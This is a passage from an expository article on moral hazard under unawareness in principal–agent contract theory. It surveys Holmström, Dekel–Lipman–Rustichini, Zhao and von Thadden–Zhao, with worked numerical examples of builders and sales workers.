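# Moral hazard with unawareness: contracts when the principal cannot foresee the agent's actions

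## Hidden actions, contracts and what it means to be unaware (to 2006)

Moral hazard arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, and cannot observe what the agent does. A homeowner cannot watch a builder all day, and an insurer does not see how carefully a policyholder drives. The principal can reward only results, which depend partly on the agent's actions and partly on luck. Since the 1970s economists have worked out what contract a principal should offer in such cases. Nearly all of that work assumes that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if the principal cannot see which one the agent takes. Models of moral hazard with unawareness drop this assumption. In them, the principal or the agent has never thought of some action, and the two sign a contract that does not account for it.

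### The standard hidden-action problem

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave the problem the form that later writers adopted. The principal offers a payment rule s(x), which fixes the agent's pay for every result x. The agent accepts or refuses. An agent who accepts privately chooses an action a, at a personal cost c(a), from a set A. Chance then plays its part, both parties see the result x, and the principal pays s(x) and keeps the rest. With a risk-neutral principal, the best contract and the action it is meant to bring about solve this programme:

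- maximise E[x − s(x) | a]
- subject to E[u(s(x)) | a] − c(a) ≥ Ū (the participation constraint)
- and E[u(s(x)) | a] − c(a) ≥ E[u(s(x)) | a′] − c(a′) for every a′ in A (the incentive constraint)

Here u is the agent's utility from money and Ū is the utility the agent would get by refusing the contract. The participation constraint ensures that the contract is worth accepting. The incentive constraint ensures that the intended action leaves the agent at least as well off as any other.

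If the agent dislikes risk, the two constraints conflict, because pay that varies with results exposes the agent to luck. In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. If the owner could see the effort, she would pay a flat sum and get an effort level of 1. When she sees only the running time, she has to make pay rise with it, and the best contract gets an effort level of 1/2. Total welfare, with a fixed weight on the repairman's share, falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

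*An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) gave a more reliable way to solve the problem. Earlier writers had replaced the incentive constraint with the condition that a small change in effort should not benefit the agent, and the economist James Mirrlees had shown that this shortcut can give wrong answers. Grossman and Hart instead took one action at a time and looked for the cheapest payments that would induce it. This is a well-behaved (convex) problem when the agent's utility separates into a part for money and a part for effort. The principal can then compare actions by the revenue each brings in minus the cost of inducing it. The method requires an inequality for every alternative action, so it can't be used without a list of the agent's possible actions.

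An agent's lack of money can also cause trouble, even when he is risk-neutral. If a risk-neutral agent has enough money, the principal can avoid the problem by in effect renting him the business for a fixed sum and letting him keep what he makes, as Holmström (2016) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. An agent without money cannot take that deal. Holmström (1979) had already noted that the agent's wealth puts a floor under the payment s(x). When that floor is zero, economists speak of limited liability.

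For example, suppose a homeowner promises a builder a bonus if the house is ready by October. Careful work gives an 80 per cent chance of that and costs the builder 20 in effort; ordinary work gives a 40 per cent chance and costs him nothing. He is risk neutral and has no other job to go to. He will work carefully only if the extra 40 points of probability raise his expected pay by at least 20, so the bonus must be at least 50. With a bonus of 50, his expected pay is 40 and his effort costs 20, which leaves him with a surplus of 20, called the agency rent, compared with refusing the job. In general the rent equals p_L·c/(p_H − p_L), where p_H and p_L are the chances of success with and without the extra effort and c is the cost of that effort. The owner could eliminate the rent by paying 30 for success and fining the builder 20 for failure, which keeps the gap between the two outcomes at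 50, but a builder with no money cannot pay the fine.

Now suppose the builder can also build on the concrete before it has cured. This shortcut gives a 90 per cent chance of finishing by October and costs him 5, but it will crack the walls in a few years. With a bonus of 50, he expects to net 40 from it, twice what he nets from careful work. The owner's contract satisfies every inequality she wrote down, but none of them rules out the shortcut, so the builder takes it.

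Nothing in the standard model guards against this. Holmström defined A as "the set of all possible actions", and in his lecture he spelled out the companion assumption: principal and agent know each other's preferences and agree on how likely each result is after each action, so the principal can forecast what the agent will do without seeing it. Even the shape of the best contract depends on the list. With a low and a high effort level, a risk-averse agent's pay satisfies

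1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)],

where f_L(x) and f_H(x) are the likelihoods of the result x under each effort level, and λ and μ are positive numbers that reflect how tightly the two constraints bind. Pay is high after results that are more likely under high effort. An early finish looks like good evidence of careful work as long as the only alternative in view is ordinary work. It's poor evidence once wet concrete is among the possibilities.

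### Several tasks, all of them foreseen

Contract theorists saw early on that agents can respond to a bonus in more than one way. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. They answered that most jobs consist of several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may stop encouraging whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Workers on piece rates may produce more units of worse quality, or wear out the machines.

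In their model the agent divides effort among tasks, and the principal pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each measured signal. Suppose the tasks are quantity and quality, and the agent's cost depends only on total effort. If the rate on quantity is higher than the rate on quality, the agent puts all his effort into quantity. A principal who needs both must therefore set the two rates equal. But a high rate on a noisy measure of quality exposes the agent to risk, for which the principal has to compensate him, so both rates must come down. If the principal has no measure of quality, it is best to pay only the fixed wage. The agent still does some work if he finds a moderate amount of it agreeable, and he has no reason to neglect quality.

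An employer can therefore encourage a task either by paying for it or by no longer paying for the tasks that compete with it. Holmström and Milgrom used the second method to explain rules as well as wages. For example, an employer can let a salesperson on commission run private errands during the day, because the commission draws their attention back to sales, but should restrict an office worker on a fixed wage more tightly.

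In one variant, the principal values only the main task, but the agent can raise the measure just as much by gaming it. The best rate is then lower than it would be if the measure could not be gamed, because the principal would also be paying for worthless performance. In his lecture, Holmström applied this to Wells Fargo, where branch managers under tight sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. By the figures he cited, the accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties, with far greater damage to its reputation.

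The argument for weak incentives is good, but it assumes that the principal knows which behavior to guard against. In the model, she knows how much each task is worth to her, how the tasks compete for the agent's time and how noisy each signal is, and she uses these to calculate how much to lower the bonus. If fake accounts have never occurred to her, her calculation leaves them out, and she sets the bonus as if the agent could not fake the measure.

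### Known risks, unknown odds and unawareness

"She did not know" can describe quite different states of mind. Consider again someone having a house built. She knows that rain may delay the work, and weather records tell her how often it does: this is a known risk, and she can price it. She also knows that the digger may strike rock, but nobody has surveyed the plot and she cannot put a figure on the chance. Here she has a known possibility of unknown probability. And it has not occurred to her that city regulations may forbid a driveway where she wants one. She gives that event no probability, not even a small one, because she has never considered it. She is unaware of it. (The driveway is a real case. The economist Oliver Hart reported that he had failed to foresee exactly this when planning his own home.)

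The Unawareness Project, a research initiative led by the economist Burkhard Schipper, mainly distinguishes "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns". Rain and rock are both known unknowns. The difference between them affects how cautious the owner should be, but she can ask the builder for a clause in both cases.

Unawareness also differs from certainty that something will not happen. A person who assigns probability zero to a driveway ban has thought about it and dismissed it. Li (2008), in *Information Structures with Unawareness*, in effect offered a test: if someone is unaware of a question, asking it gives her information. Asking the owner "Have you checked with the city about the driveway?" changes what she does next, even though the question contains no fact about the regulations.

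A person can, however, know that she is prone to such gaps, which is called awareness of unawareness. Anyone who has built a house before expects surprises without being able to name them. This awareness can justify a reserve fund or a cautious contract, and the worst-case contracts that economists have designed since 2015 suit a principal in this position. But she still doesn't know which clause is missing.

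### Why ordinary state spaces leave no room for unawareness

Economists usually describe uncertainty with a state space, a set Ω of states that each completely describe how the world might be. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. In each state a person considers certain states possible, and she knows an event if it holds in all of them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that this framework cannot represent unawareness in any nontrivial way.

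They asked for three properties:

- Plausibility: a person who is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it.
- KU introspection: a person never knows that she is unaware of a particular event. (She may know that she is unaware of something.)
- AU introspection: a person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that in some state a person is unaware of an event E. By AU introspection she is unaware of a further event, namely "she is unaware of E". Plausibility applies to this event like any other, so she does not know that she does not know it. By KU introspection, however, she never knows it in any state, which means that "she does not know that she is unaware of E" holds in every state and is simply the whole space Ω. So she does not know Ω. Writing K for "knows", U for "is unaware of"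 and ¬ for "not":

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω).

Someone who does not know Ω does not know something that is true however the world turns out. Standard models assume that people always know Ω, a property called necessitation, so by the chain above there is no state in which a person is unaware of anything. Dropping necessitation alone does not help, because standard models also assume monotonicity, which means that someone who knows an event knows everything that follows from it. Every event implies Ω, so a person who does not know Ω knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues then dropped both assumptions and kept only a much weaker one, that a person who is aware of a statement knows obvious truths about it, such as that the statement implies itself. They found that even then, anyone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

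In one example of the problem, Sherlock Holmes's dog barks at human intruders and his cat howls at canine ones. One night there is silence. Holmes infers that nobody came, but Watson draws no inference and still thinks that a man, a dog or nobody may have come. Watson does not know that there was a human intruder, does not know that he does not know it, and so on without end, which looks like unawareness. But in this model he is "unaware" of a human intruder only in the state with no intruder, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "there was no intruder" are the same event. Since Watson is aware of the possibility that there was no intruder, he is also aware of the possibility that he is unaware of a human intruder.

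Fritz and Lederman, in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016), argued that the theorem does not establish this conclusion, and that two of the three notions of awareness they distinguished may fit standard state spaces well enough. Rathke, in *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023), pointed out that a person with real gaps in awareness violates necessitation anyway, so necessitation cannot count against the standard model, and proposed a revised version. But Dekel and colleagues had already granted that necessitation must be dropped, and their last result does not assume it. The weaker assumption about obvious truths remains in dispute, but it is hard to give up because a person who has thought of rain surely knows that if it rains, it rains.

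### A missing question

Dekel and colleagues traced the problem to the use of states for two purposes. A state is the analyst's complete description of the world, but it is also supposed to be the description that the person herself has in mind. If she is unaware of something, her descriptions should be less complete than the analyst's.

Two papers independently turned this into a working model. Li's circulated from 2003, and *Interactive Unawareness*, by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2006. Li treated a state as a list of answers to questions. For the house, the questions might be whether it rains in September and whether the city allows the driveway, which gives a full space of four states. An owner who has never thought about the driveway has a space with only two states, "rain" and "dry", and neither contains an answer about the driveway.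 Anything she learns reaches her without the part about the driveway.

Unawareness cannot be modeled by deleting states from the full space. If we delete the two states in which the city forbids the driveway, the city allows it in both remaining states, so the owner is certain that it is allowed. She can hold that mistaken belief only if she has thought about driveways. This is why Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Unawareness and Contracts* (2010), described an unaware person as missing a whole dimension of the state space rather than individual states.

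Heifetz and colleagues ordered many such spaces from poor to rich vocabulary. In a poor space an event may be neither true nor false, because nobody can state it there. The proof then fails at one step, because "She does not know that she is unaware of E" no longer holds everywhere, only in spaces rich enough to express E. It follows only that she does not know a truism stated in words she lacks, which is not a contradiction. The three properties of Dekel and colleagues all hold in the new model, and the person still knows a good deal about the matters she has thought of.

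Their model also covers several people, as a model of contracts must. Their example is the sale of a firm normally worth 100. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would lower its value but not of an innovation that would raise it, while the buyer has thought only of the innovation. In standard theory, two rational people who share a view of the odds do not trade merely because their information differs, since each would take the other's willingness to trade as a warning. Here they can trade because neither can imagine what the other has in mind. One party may also know what the other has missed, as when a builder is aware of the shortcut with the concrete and knows that the owner is not.

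### Default actions

Even when a party is unaware of a dimension, some action still occurs in it. The builder either lets the concrete cure or does not, whether or not the owner has thought about it. A model of contracts must therefore specify a default action, which is what an unaware party does, or assumes the other does, in a dimension she has not considered. Zhao's thesis contains cases that need one. An employee may never have thought of taking a course to become more productive, or of wasting time on an online game at the office. A natural default is that he does neither. A car buyer who has not considered that the dealer might quietly change the specifications acts as though the car will come as shown.

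The homeowner's error can be stated precisely in terms of defaults. Suppose the builder chooses both effort e and treatment of the concrete d, with proper curing, d₀, as the default. The owner believes that the incentive constraint compares (e, d₀) with (e′, d₀) for every other effort level e′, but the builder compares (e, d₀) with every pair (e′, d′). Zhao's 2008 model is built on this difference.

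The modeller has to choose the default action, and this choice affects whether unawareness helps or hurts the employer. When an employee works by default because he has never thought of idling, his unawareness saves the employer money, but when he goes without training because he has never thought of it, the employer loses output.

### Unforeseen contingencies and foreseen payoffs

An incomplete contract leaves out some actions or events that affect what the parties get. In "Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts" (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that unforeseen events need not make contracts incomplete and therefore worse.

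Suppose the homeowner and the builder expect some extra job to come up but cannot say what it will be. They know that it will cost the builder 15, that it will be worth either 10 or 30 to the owner, and the odds of each. They can agree today to describe the job when it appears, and that the builder will do it for 15 if it is worth 30 to her. Both parties will be able to see what the job is worth, but a court can't check it, so the contract adds a round of announcements, with challenges and fines that make it best for both to tell the truth. Under certain conditions, in particular about whether the parties can renegotiate later, the result is the same as if they had been able to list every conceivable job in advance.

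Maskin and Tirole's argument requires the parties to foresee possible payoffs and their probabilities, though not the events that produce them. Unawareness removes this premise. The owner who has not thought of city regulations works out what her house may be worth from the two states she has in mind, rain and dry. If a ban on the driveway would cut the value by 40, neither state includes that loss. She assigns it no probability, not even zero, and sees no reason to pay a lawyer for a clause about it. Maskin and Tirole's parties resemble people who know there are events they are unaware of and can still estimate how those events would affect their payoffs.

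Hidden actions make the premise even harder to satisfy. The round of announcements works because both parties observe what has happened, even if a court cannot. When the builder rushes the concrete, only he knows. The owner has no idea that there is anything to report, and so has no basis for challenging him.

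## The first model: employer or worker may miss an action (2008)

Zhao (2008), in *Moral Hazard With Unawareness*, added unforeseen actions, such as the builder's shortcut, to the standard hidden-action model. In his version, the principal and the agent may each be unaware of some of their own actions and some of the other's. The principal may also be wrong about what the agent has thought of. Zhao asked what contract she would offer, what would happen after they signed it, and whether a party always gains by being aware of more.

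### Who may be unaware of what

In his thesis, Zhao gave examples of several kinds of unawareness. The principal may overlook something the agent can do. An inexperienced employer may not have thought that her staff can improve this year's results at the expense of later ones, and an investor may not have thought that an entrepreneur could take the money to a casino. The agent can also overlook something about the principal. A worker may accept a job for the wage without having thought about working conditions at all, then find after starting that they are terrible. People also overlook their own options. A firm that pays for a new technology to improve its own production may never think of selling the machines to others.

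The principal can also be wrong about what the agent is aware of. An employer who has thought of some trick may wrongly assume that her staff know it too, or that they don't. An employer who has never thought of the trick can't make either mistake, because she never considers whether her staff know it.

### From the employer's view to the contract

The model runs in four steps:

1. The principal considers the actions she has in mind, both her own and the agent's, and forms a view of which ones the agent has in mind.
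2. She decides what to pay and what to mention in the contract. If she names an action that the agent had not thought of, he becomes aware of it.
3. The agent accepts or refuses, judging the contract by the actions he now has in mind.
4. If he accepts, both parties act, and either may do something that the other had not thought of.

Chen and Zhao (2013), in *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*, later wrote models of this type in a compact notation. Let D be the set of all dimensions in which the two parties act, such as effort, training or the date on which wages go out. The agent begins with some of these in mind, W. The principal can mention others, V, in the contract, and Chen and Zhao assume that he understands them at once, so that he then has W ∪ V in mind. In every other dimension he follows his default action and assumes that the principal follows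 hers. In slightly simplified form, he therefore values a contract as

u_V(s) = u(s, d_V),

where u is his true utility, s lists what the parties do in the dimensions he has in mind, and d_V lists the default actions in all the others.

The principal then chooses V, along with the contract's terms and her own actions, to maximise her payoff, subject to the usual participation and incentive constraints as the agent sees them. Both constraints use u_V instead of the agent's true utility, and the incentive constraint compares the agreed action only with others he has in mind.

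In the standard problem, the list of actions is fixed. Here the principal partly controls it, because every dimension she adds to V gives the agent more actions to choose from. This helps her if she wants him to do something he would not have thought of, such as taking a course. But it also gives him more alternatives that he might prefer to the action she intends.

Chen and Zhao's principal is aware of everything and knows exactly what the agent has in mind. The principal in the 2008 model may be unaware of some things and may misjudge what the agent has in mind. We can think of her as solving the same problem with her own list of dimensions in place of D and her guess about the agent in place of W. Zhao called such people "locally" rational because they reason correctly from the picture they have, which may lack something important. A solution must therefore describe both the contract that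 looks best to the principal and what the parties actually do under it. The two may differ, as they did for the homeowner and her builder.

In an example from Chen and Zhao, the agent is the one surprised. A university offers a professor an ordinary post, which has to include campus housing, and a specially arranged post. It does not tell him that it can withdraw the housing from the special post. The ordinary post is worth 1 to each side, and the professor can also get 1 by staying where he is. With housing, the special post is worth 2 to him and 0 to the university. Without housing, these values are reversed. He takes the special post expecting 2, but the university withdraws the housing and he gets 0. The university has not broken the contract, because in this model a court enforces only what the parties wrote down.

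A more suspicious professor might have saved himself by asking why the university would offer him the special post. As far as he can tell, the post leaves the university with 0 when it could have had 1. The 2008 model does not rely on this kind of suspicion, and the worker in the next example just compares the options he knows.

### A sales bonus and a trick

The numbers in this example are invented. A worker sells a product, and sales are worth either 10 or 0 to his employer. Working costs him 2 and gives a 0.8 probability that sales are worth 10. Shirking costs him nothing, but the probability is then 0.2. His outside option is worth 0, both sides are risk-neutral, and pay cannot be negative.

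The employer offers a bonus b for high sales. The worker prefers working to shirking if 0.8b − 2 ≥ 0.2b, so b must be at least 3.33. At that bonus the employer expects 0.8 × (10 − 3.33) = 5.33, and the worker expects 0.8 × 3.33 − 2 = 0.67, which is his agency rent. If she offers no bonus, he shirks and she expects 2.

Now suppose the worker can also manipulate sales, for example by promising customers refunds that the firm will have to honour next year. This costs him 0.5 and makes high sales certain, but it costs the employer 12 after he has collected his bonus. The default is not to manipulate. The outcome depends on who has thought of manipulating sales and, if the employer has, on what she believes about the worker.

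| Case | Bonus | What the worker does | Employer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Neither is aware of manipulation | 3.33 | works | 5.33 | 0.67 |
| 2. Only the worker is aware | 3.33 | manipulates | −5.33 | 2.83 |
| 3. Both are aware, and the employer knows it | 0 | shirks | 2 | 0 |
| 4. The employer is aware and wrongly thinks the worker is too | 0 | shirks | 2 | 0 |
| 5. The employer is aware, knows the worker is not, and stays silent | 3.33 | works | 5.33 | 0.67 |

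In case 2 the employer offers the same contract as in case 1 and expects the same result. The worker manipulates, because that yields 3.33 − 0.5 = 2.83, while working yields 0.67. Sales are high, so the employer pays the bonus, but refunds then leave her with 10 − 3.33 − 12 = −5.33. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions of case 2, and some economists find such results too obvious to need a model. The comparisons between the other cases are less obvious.

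One of them is that both sides do better in case 1, where nobody has thought of manipulation, than in case 3, where both have. Total payoffs fall from 6 to 2. Although nobody manipulates in case 3, the bonus is unusable because the worker could.

The worker in case 2 has no reason to warn his employer, because she would withdraw the bonus if she learned of the trick, and he would lose 2.83. She would gain 7.33, so a reward of 3 for pointing out the problem before she sets the bonus would leave both better off than in case 2. But she has no reason to offer that reward unless she suspects that she is unaware of something and that it might be worth paying to learn.

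### Why a larger bonus cannot restore work

An employer who sees that her staff are not working may be tempted to raise the bonus. In case 3 this makes matters worse. The worker's advantage from manipulating rather than working is

(b − 0.5) − (0.8b − 2) = 1.5 + 0.2b.

This is already positive when there is no bonus, because manipulation takes him less effort than work, and it grows as the bonus rises, because manipulation is more likely to produce high sales. Once the bonus exceeds 0.625, he also prefers manipulating to shirking. Below that level he shirks, and the employer would be paying for sales she would have had anyway. So her best bonus is zero. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) reached a similar conclusion about employers who know their staff can game a measure.

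She cannot solve the problem by paying something for low sales either. Working leaves a 20 per cent chance of low sales and manipulation leaves none, so to make working more attractive than manipulation, she would have to pay at least 7.5 more for low sales than for high ones. But to make working more attractive than shirking, she has to pay at least 3.33 more for high sales than for low ones, so no contract based on sales alone can do both.

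The result depends on manipulation having a low cost to the worker, because an unlisted action matters only if it gives the agent a higher payoff than the intended one under the contract the principal has written. If manipulation cost the worker 3 instead of 0.5, then at a bonus of 3.33 he would get 0.33 from manipulating and 0.67 from working, so he would keep working. His awareness of manipulation would make no difference, and the employer would not need to know about it as long as she kept the bonus below 5.

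### What the employer thinks the worker knows

In cases 4 and 5, the employer is aware of manipulation but the worker is not. In case 4, she wrongly thinks he is aware of it, so she gives up on the bonus and is 3.33 worse off than in case 5. He is worse off too, because he would have worked for the bonus and kept a rent of 0.67. Nothing corrects her mistake, because she expects him to shirk without a bonus and he does.

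The opposite mistake is worse for her. If she thinks the worker is unaware of manipulation when he is aware of it, she offers 3.33 and gets −5.33, the same as if she were unaware of it herself.

Suppose she isn't sure whether he has thought of it and puts the probability that he has at q. The bonus then brings her 5.33 − 10.67q on average, while offering none brings her 2 for certain, so she should offer it only if q is below about 0.31. She may therefore be right to give up a bonus that works on most of her staff, because she loses so much on the others.

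### When awareness hurts

Zhao concluded in his article that awareness is not always valuable, which the abstract calls a negative result. In his thesis, he described how the value of awareness depends on whose actions a party becomes aware of.

A party can end up worse off by becoming aware of more of its own actions, even though it doesn't have to take them. Zhao's example is the firm that has paid a research institute to develop a new technology. The firm realises that it could sell the machines to other companies, and does so, expecting a profit. It has not considered that the institute might patent the invention. The sales turn out to be illegal, and the firm is worse off than if it had never thought of selling. Ostrizek (2014), in *Essays on Contract Theory with Unawareness of Actions*, summarised the example as showing that more awareness of one's own actions is sure to help only if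 one is also aware of the actions the other party has in mind.

Zhao found that a principal who becomes aware of more of the agent's actions does at least as well as before, provided that the agent is not aware of more than she believes. He reasoned that if she knows of an action the agent has missed, she can choose whether to tell him.

Sometimes the employer does better by telling the worker about an action he has missed. Suppose the sales example has no trick but includes a course that the worker has never thought of taking. The course costs him 0.4 and makes high sales certain if he also works. If the employer mentions it in the contract, a bonus of 3 is enough, because taking the course and working gives him 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, the same as shirking. Her payoff rises from 5.33 to 7. His falls slightly, from 0.67 to 0.6, because high sales are now better evidence that he worked, so she can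 motivate him with a smaller rent. With manipulation, the employer says nothing, as in case 5.

The proviso about the agent is needed. Suppose an employer has not thought of asking for more than minimal effort. She offers no bonus, the worker shirks, and her payoff is 2. She then realizes that he could work harder and introduces the bonus of 3.33. If he already knows how to manipulate sales and she does not suspect it, her payoff falls to −5.33. Her new idea was correct, but it left her worse off because the lack of a bonus had been protecting her from manipulation.

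In case 4, the employer has also become aware of an action of the worker's, and the worker is not aware of more than she believes he is. Yet she gets 2, while an employer who had never thought of manipulation would have got 5.33. Zhao's reasoning does not cover her because it applies only when the principal can see that the agent has missed the action, and so can choose whether to mention it. She wrongly believes the worker already knows about manipulation, so she thinks there is nothing to reveal. Becoming aware of manipulation is harmless to her only if she does not also make this mistake.

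Learning more about the principal's actions does not necessarily help the agent, even if he becomes aware of every action she is aware of. Zhao explained that the principal can rely on an unaware agent to take a certain action. If he were aware of more, he would act differently. The principal foresees this and offers him a different contract, under which he may be unable to get what he had before.

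The same thing can happen when a worker discovers an option of his own. Suppose the worker in case 5 thinks of manipulation. If his employer does not notice that he has, she keeps paying the bonus and his payoff rises from 0.67 to 2.83. If she notices, she withdraws the bonus and he gets 0. Even if he does not intend to manipulate, he would rather she thought him incapable of it, unless he can prove his intention to her.

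Economists have also studied the value of awareness to a person acting alone. Quiggin (2016), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, defined this value by analogy with the value of information, for decision makers who may be unaware of some states of nature. He showed that the two values add up to a constant, so a person who stands to gain more from awareness stands to gain less from information. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, found that information can have a negative value for a person acting alone, which cannot happen in the standard model without unawareness. The person in his model understands her available actions and payoffs, and her beliefs about the events she is aware of are correct. But her awareness varies with the state of the world, and she misinterprets what this reveals.

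So awareness and information can do harm for different reasons. The worker loses because his employer notices that he has thought of manipulation and changes the contract. The firm with the machines loses because it acts on an incomplete picture, even if the institute does not change its behaviour. Avoiding this mistake requires knowing still more, but knowing more would not help the worker, because his loss comes from what his employer knows about him.

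### The effect of naming an action

Employers often respond to a newly discovered trick by forbidding it. Suppose the employer in case 5 adds a clause to her contract: "Staff must not promise customers refunds in order to raise sales." She cannot observe such promises, and by the time the refunds come in she can no longer trace them to anyone. Before reading the clause, the worker was choosing between working and shirking. Now he knows of a third option, which pays him 2.83 at a bonus of 3.33. If he takes it, the ban costs the employer 10.67. If she expects this and drops the bonus, the ban still costs her 3.33.

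von Thadden and Zhao (2012), in *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, made this point about shirking. An employer who knows that an employee has not thought of some way to shirk may do better not to regulate it, because regulating it makes the employee aware of it and obliges her to pay for incentives against it. A gap in a contract may therefore be deliberate. Ostrizek remarked in passing that bans focus people's attention, and suggested that unawareness might help to explain the attraction of forbidden fruit.

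Bans can also backfire for a reason unrelated to awareness. Von Thadden and Zhao cite the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, who argued that restrictions signal distrust and that agents perform less well as a result. Falk and Kosfeld's experimental evidence fits that explanation. An employer worried about seeming distrustful could explain why she needs the rule, but her explanation would not make the worker forget the action that the ban brought to his attention.

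Whether naming the action does harm depends largely on whether she can enforce the ban. Suppose that an audit catches manipulation with probability d, that a worker who is caught loses his bonus, and that the audit costs nothing and never accuses an honest worker. He will then work rather than manipulate if

0.8b − 2 ≥ (1 − d)b − 0.5, or (d − 0.2)b ≥ 1.5.

Unlike in case 3, raising the bonus can help when there is an audit, because the worker has more to lose if he is caught. If the audit catches 20 per cent of cases or fewer, however, no bonus is large enough. At 50 per cent, a bonus of 5 restores work and the employer gets 4, but she still does better to say nothing to a worker who has never thought of manipulation, because he would work for 3.33 anyway. At 65 per cent, the original bonus of 3.33 is enough, and telling the worker about the manipulation no longer costs her anything. If refunds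 can be traced to the worker in time, she can get the same protection without an audit by holding back the bonus until they would have shown up.

These calculations assume that the worker breaks any rule he gains from breaking. Real employees may obey a ban because they think it right, even when nobody can check. If the employer stays silent, she loses on the workers who think of the trick themselves, assuming they all use it. If she forbids it, every worker learns of it, and she loses on those who ignore the ban. At the same bonus, an unenforceable ban is therefore worth having if fewer workers would ignore it than would have thought of the trick unprompted. It is most likely to backfire when the trick is obscure and the staff have few scruples. If everyone in the trade already knows the trick, the ban tells workers nothing new.

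Silence is also riskier for the employer than the table suggests. In case 5 the worker stays unaware as long as she says nothing, because in the model he can learn more only from the contract. In a real sales office, a colleague or customer may mention refunds. If that happens after he has signed and the bonus is still in place, the employer is in case 2, except that she knew about manipulation all along.

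## Agents who do not know all their own options (2009 to 2014)

The papers that followed Zhao's mostly studied the reverse of the homeowner's problem. In these papers, the principal knows every action and event that matters, and the agent is unaware of some of them. This case is easier to analyse. A principal who is unaware herself writes a contract for the problem she sees, but one who knows what the agent has missed can compare the effects of mentioning it and keeping quiet. Economists can then find her best contract with the usual methods.

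Von Thadden and Zhao, who submitted the first version of their paper in 2009, also used the reverse case to give a new answer to Holmström and Milgrom's question of why so many employers pay a flat wage. They argued that many people work decently out of habit and have never considered how hard to work, and that a detailed bonus scheme would prompt them to consider it. Some economists had earlier suggested a different explanation, that bonuses crowd out people's own motivation.

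### Habit or incentives

In their model, a worker who has not thought about his effort supplies a default level τ. He may look after his tools because his parents taught him to, or be friendly to customers by temperament. He may never have thought of the activity, or he may know of it but not see how it affects his results. Either way, the default effort is a burden to him, and he knows from experience how tiring the job is, so he judges correctly whether the wage is worth it.

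The employer can leave effort out of the contract and pay a flat wage that just covers the cost of the default. In the notation used earlier, her profit is then

π(τ) = E[x | τ] − u⁻¹(Ū + c(τ)).

If the contract does not mention effort, the principal earns the most when the worker's default effort equals the level she would ask for if she could observe it, and less when the default is higher or lower. If she does describe effort in the contract, the worker understands that he has a choice, and she faces the standard hidden-action problem, in which she must pay him extra to bear risk. Her profit then does not depend on his default effort.

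So there is a range of defaults around the ideal level for which she does better to say nothing. An invented example shows how wide the range can be. Each unit of effort adds 10 to expected output, effort a costs the worker a²/2, and refusing the job is worth 0 to him. If the employer could see effort, she would ask for 10 units and make 100 − 50 = 50. Since she cannot, she pays a wage plus a share b of output. He responds with a = 10b, but the variation in his pay bothers him as much as a certain loss of 50b². She has to make up for both costs, which leaves her

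100b − 50b² − 50b².

The best share is 1/2. He supplies 5 units, and she makes 25.

If she says nothing about effort, she pays a flat wage of τ²/2 and makes 10τ − τ²/2, which is more than 25 for any default between about 2.9 and 17.1. A worker who supplies 3 units out of habit earns her more than one who supplies 5 in response to a bonus, because she need not pay the first for bearing risk. In von Thadden and Zhao's own numerical example, saying nothing is best for defaults between 0.18 and 0.64, while the best incentive contract induces an effort of only 0.23.

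The employer also does better to tell a worker that he could do less if his default effort is too high. For example, a worker who supplies 18 units by default produces 180, but the wage has to cover a cost of 162. Von Thadden and Zhao had in mind people such as the engineer who perfects a product far beyond what customers want.

### Why unawareness reinforces itself

An employer usually can't tell which of her workers have thought about their effort. Suppose the default effort in the example is 8 units. At a flat wage of 32, she makes 48 on each unaware worker. An aware worker takes the same wage and does nothing, so she loses 32 on him.

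She might offer the aware workers a separate contract with a bonus. If that contract mentions effort, the unaware workers will read it too. She can avoid this by leaving effort out of both contracts, since an aware worker can tell from the bonus alone how hard he should work. But he will choose the flat wage unless the bonus contract gives him at least as much as he gets by posing as unaware.

She therefore gives the unaware workers a share of output as well. The share doesn't change their effort, and she has to compensate them for the risk, but it makes their contract less attractive to someone who intends to idle. The table shows her best policy in the example.

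| Share of workers who are aware | What she does | Share of output paid to unaware workers | Rent of an aware worker | Her profit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | says nothing about effort | 0 | – | 48 |
| 10% | says nothing | 0.15 | 21.1 | 41.4 |
| 50% | says nothing | 0.45 | 6.1 | 28.3 |
| above 72% | tells everyone | none remain unaware | 0 | 25 |

As the share of aware workers grows, silence becomes less profitable, while the profit from telling everyone stays at 25. In the example, the two are equal when about 72 per cent of the workers are aware. Von Thadden and Zhao proved that such a threshold exists whatever form the contracts take. They also showed that it is below 100 per cent as long as aware workers would earn no rent if everyone knew, and the default differs from the effort that the best incentive contract would bring about.

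Unawareness is self-reinforcing because the employer profits from preserving it when few workers have thought about their effort. Once most of them have, she does better by making the rest aware too. Two firms with the same technology could therefore end up with different cultures, one relying on habit and flat wages and the other on bonuses. The paper suggests that finance may have moved from the first to the second in the late 1980s and 1990s, but it offers no evidence, and the model covers only a single period.

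The aware workers have no reason to inform their colleagues, because they earn a rent only as long as the employer is trying not to alert the others. The unaware workers would not gain from being told, since they get exactly the value of their outside option either way. Von Thadden and Zhao concluded that a public campaign to inform workers would not improve matters, but noted that this depends on the employer knowing every choice the workers have.

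### Several tasks, and workers without money

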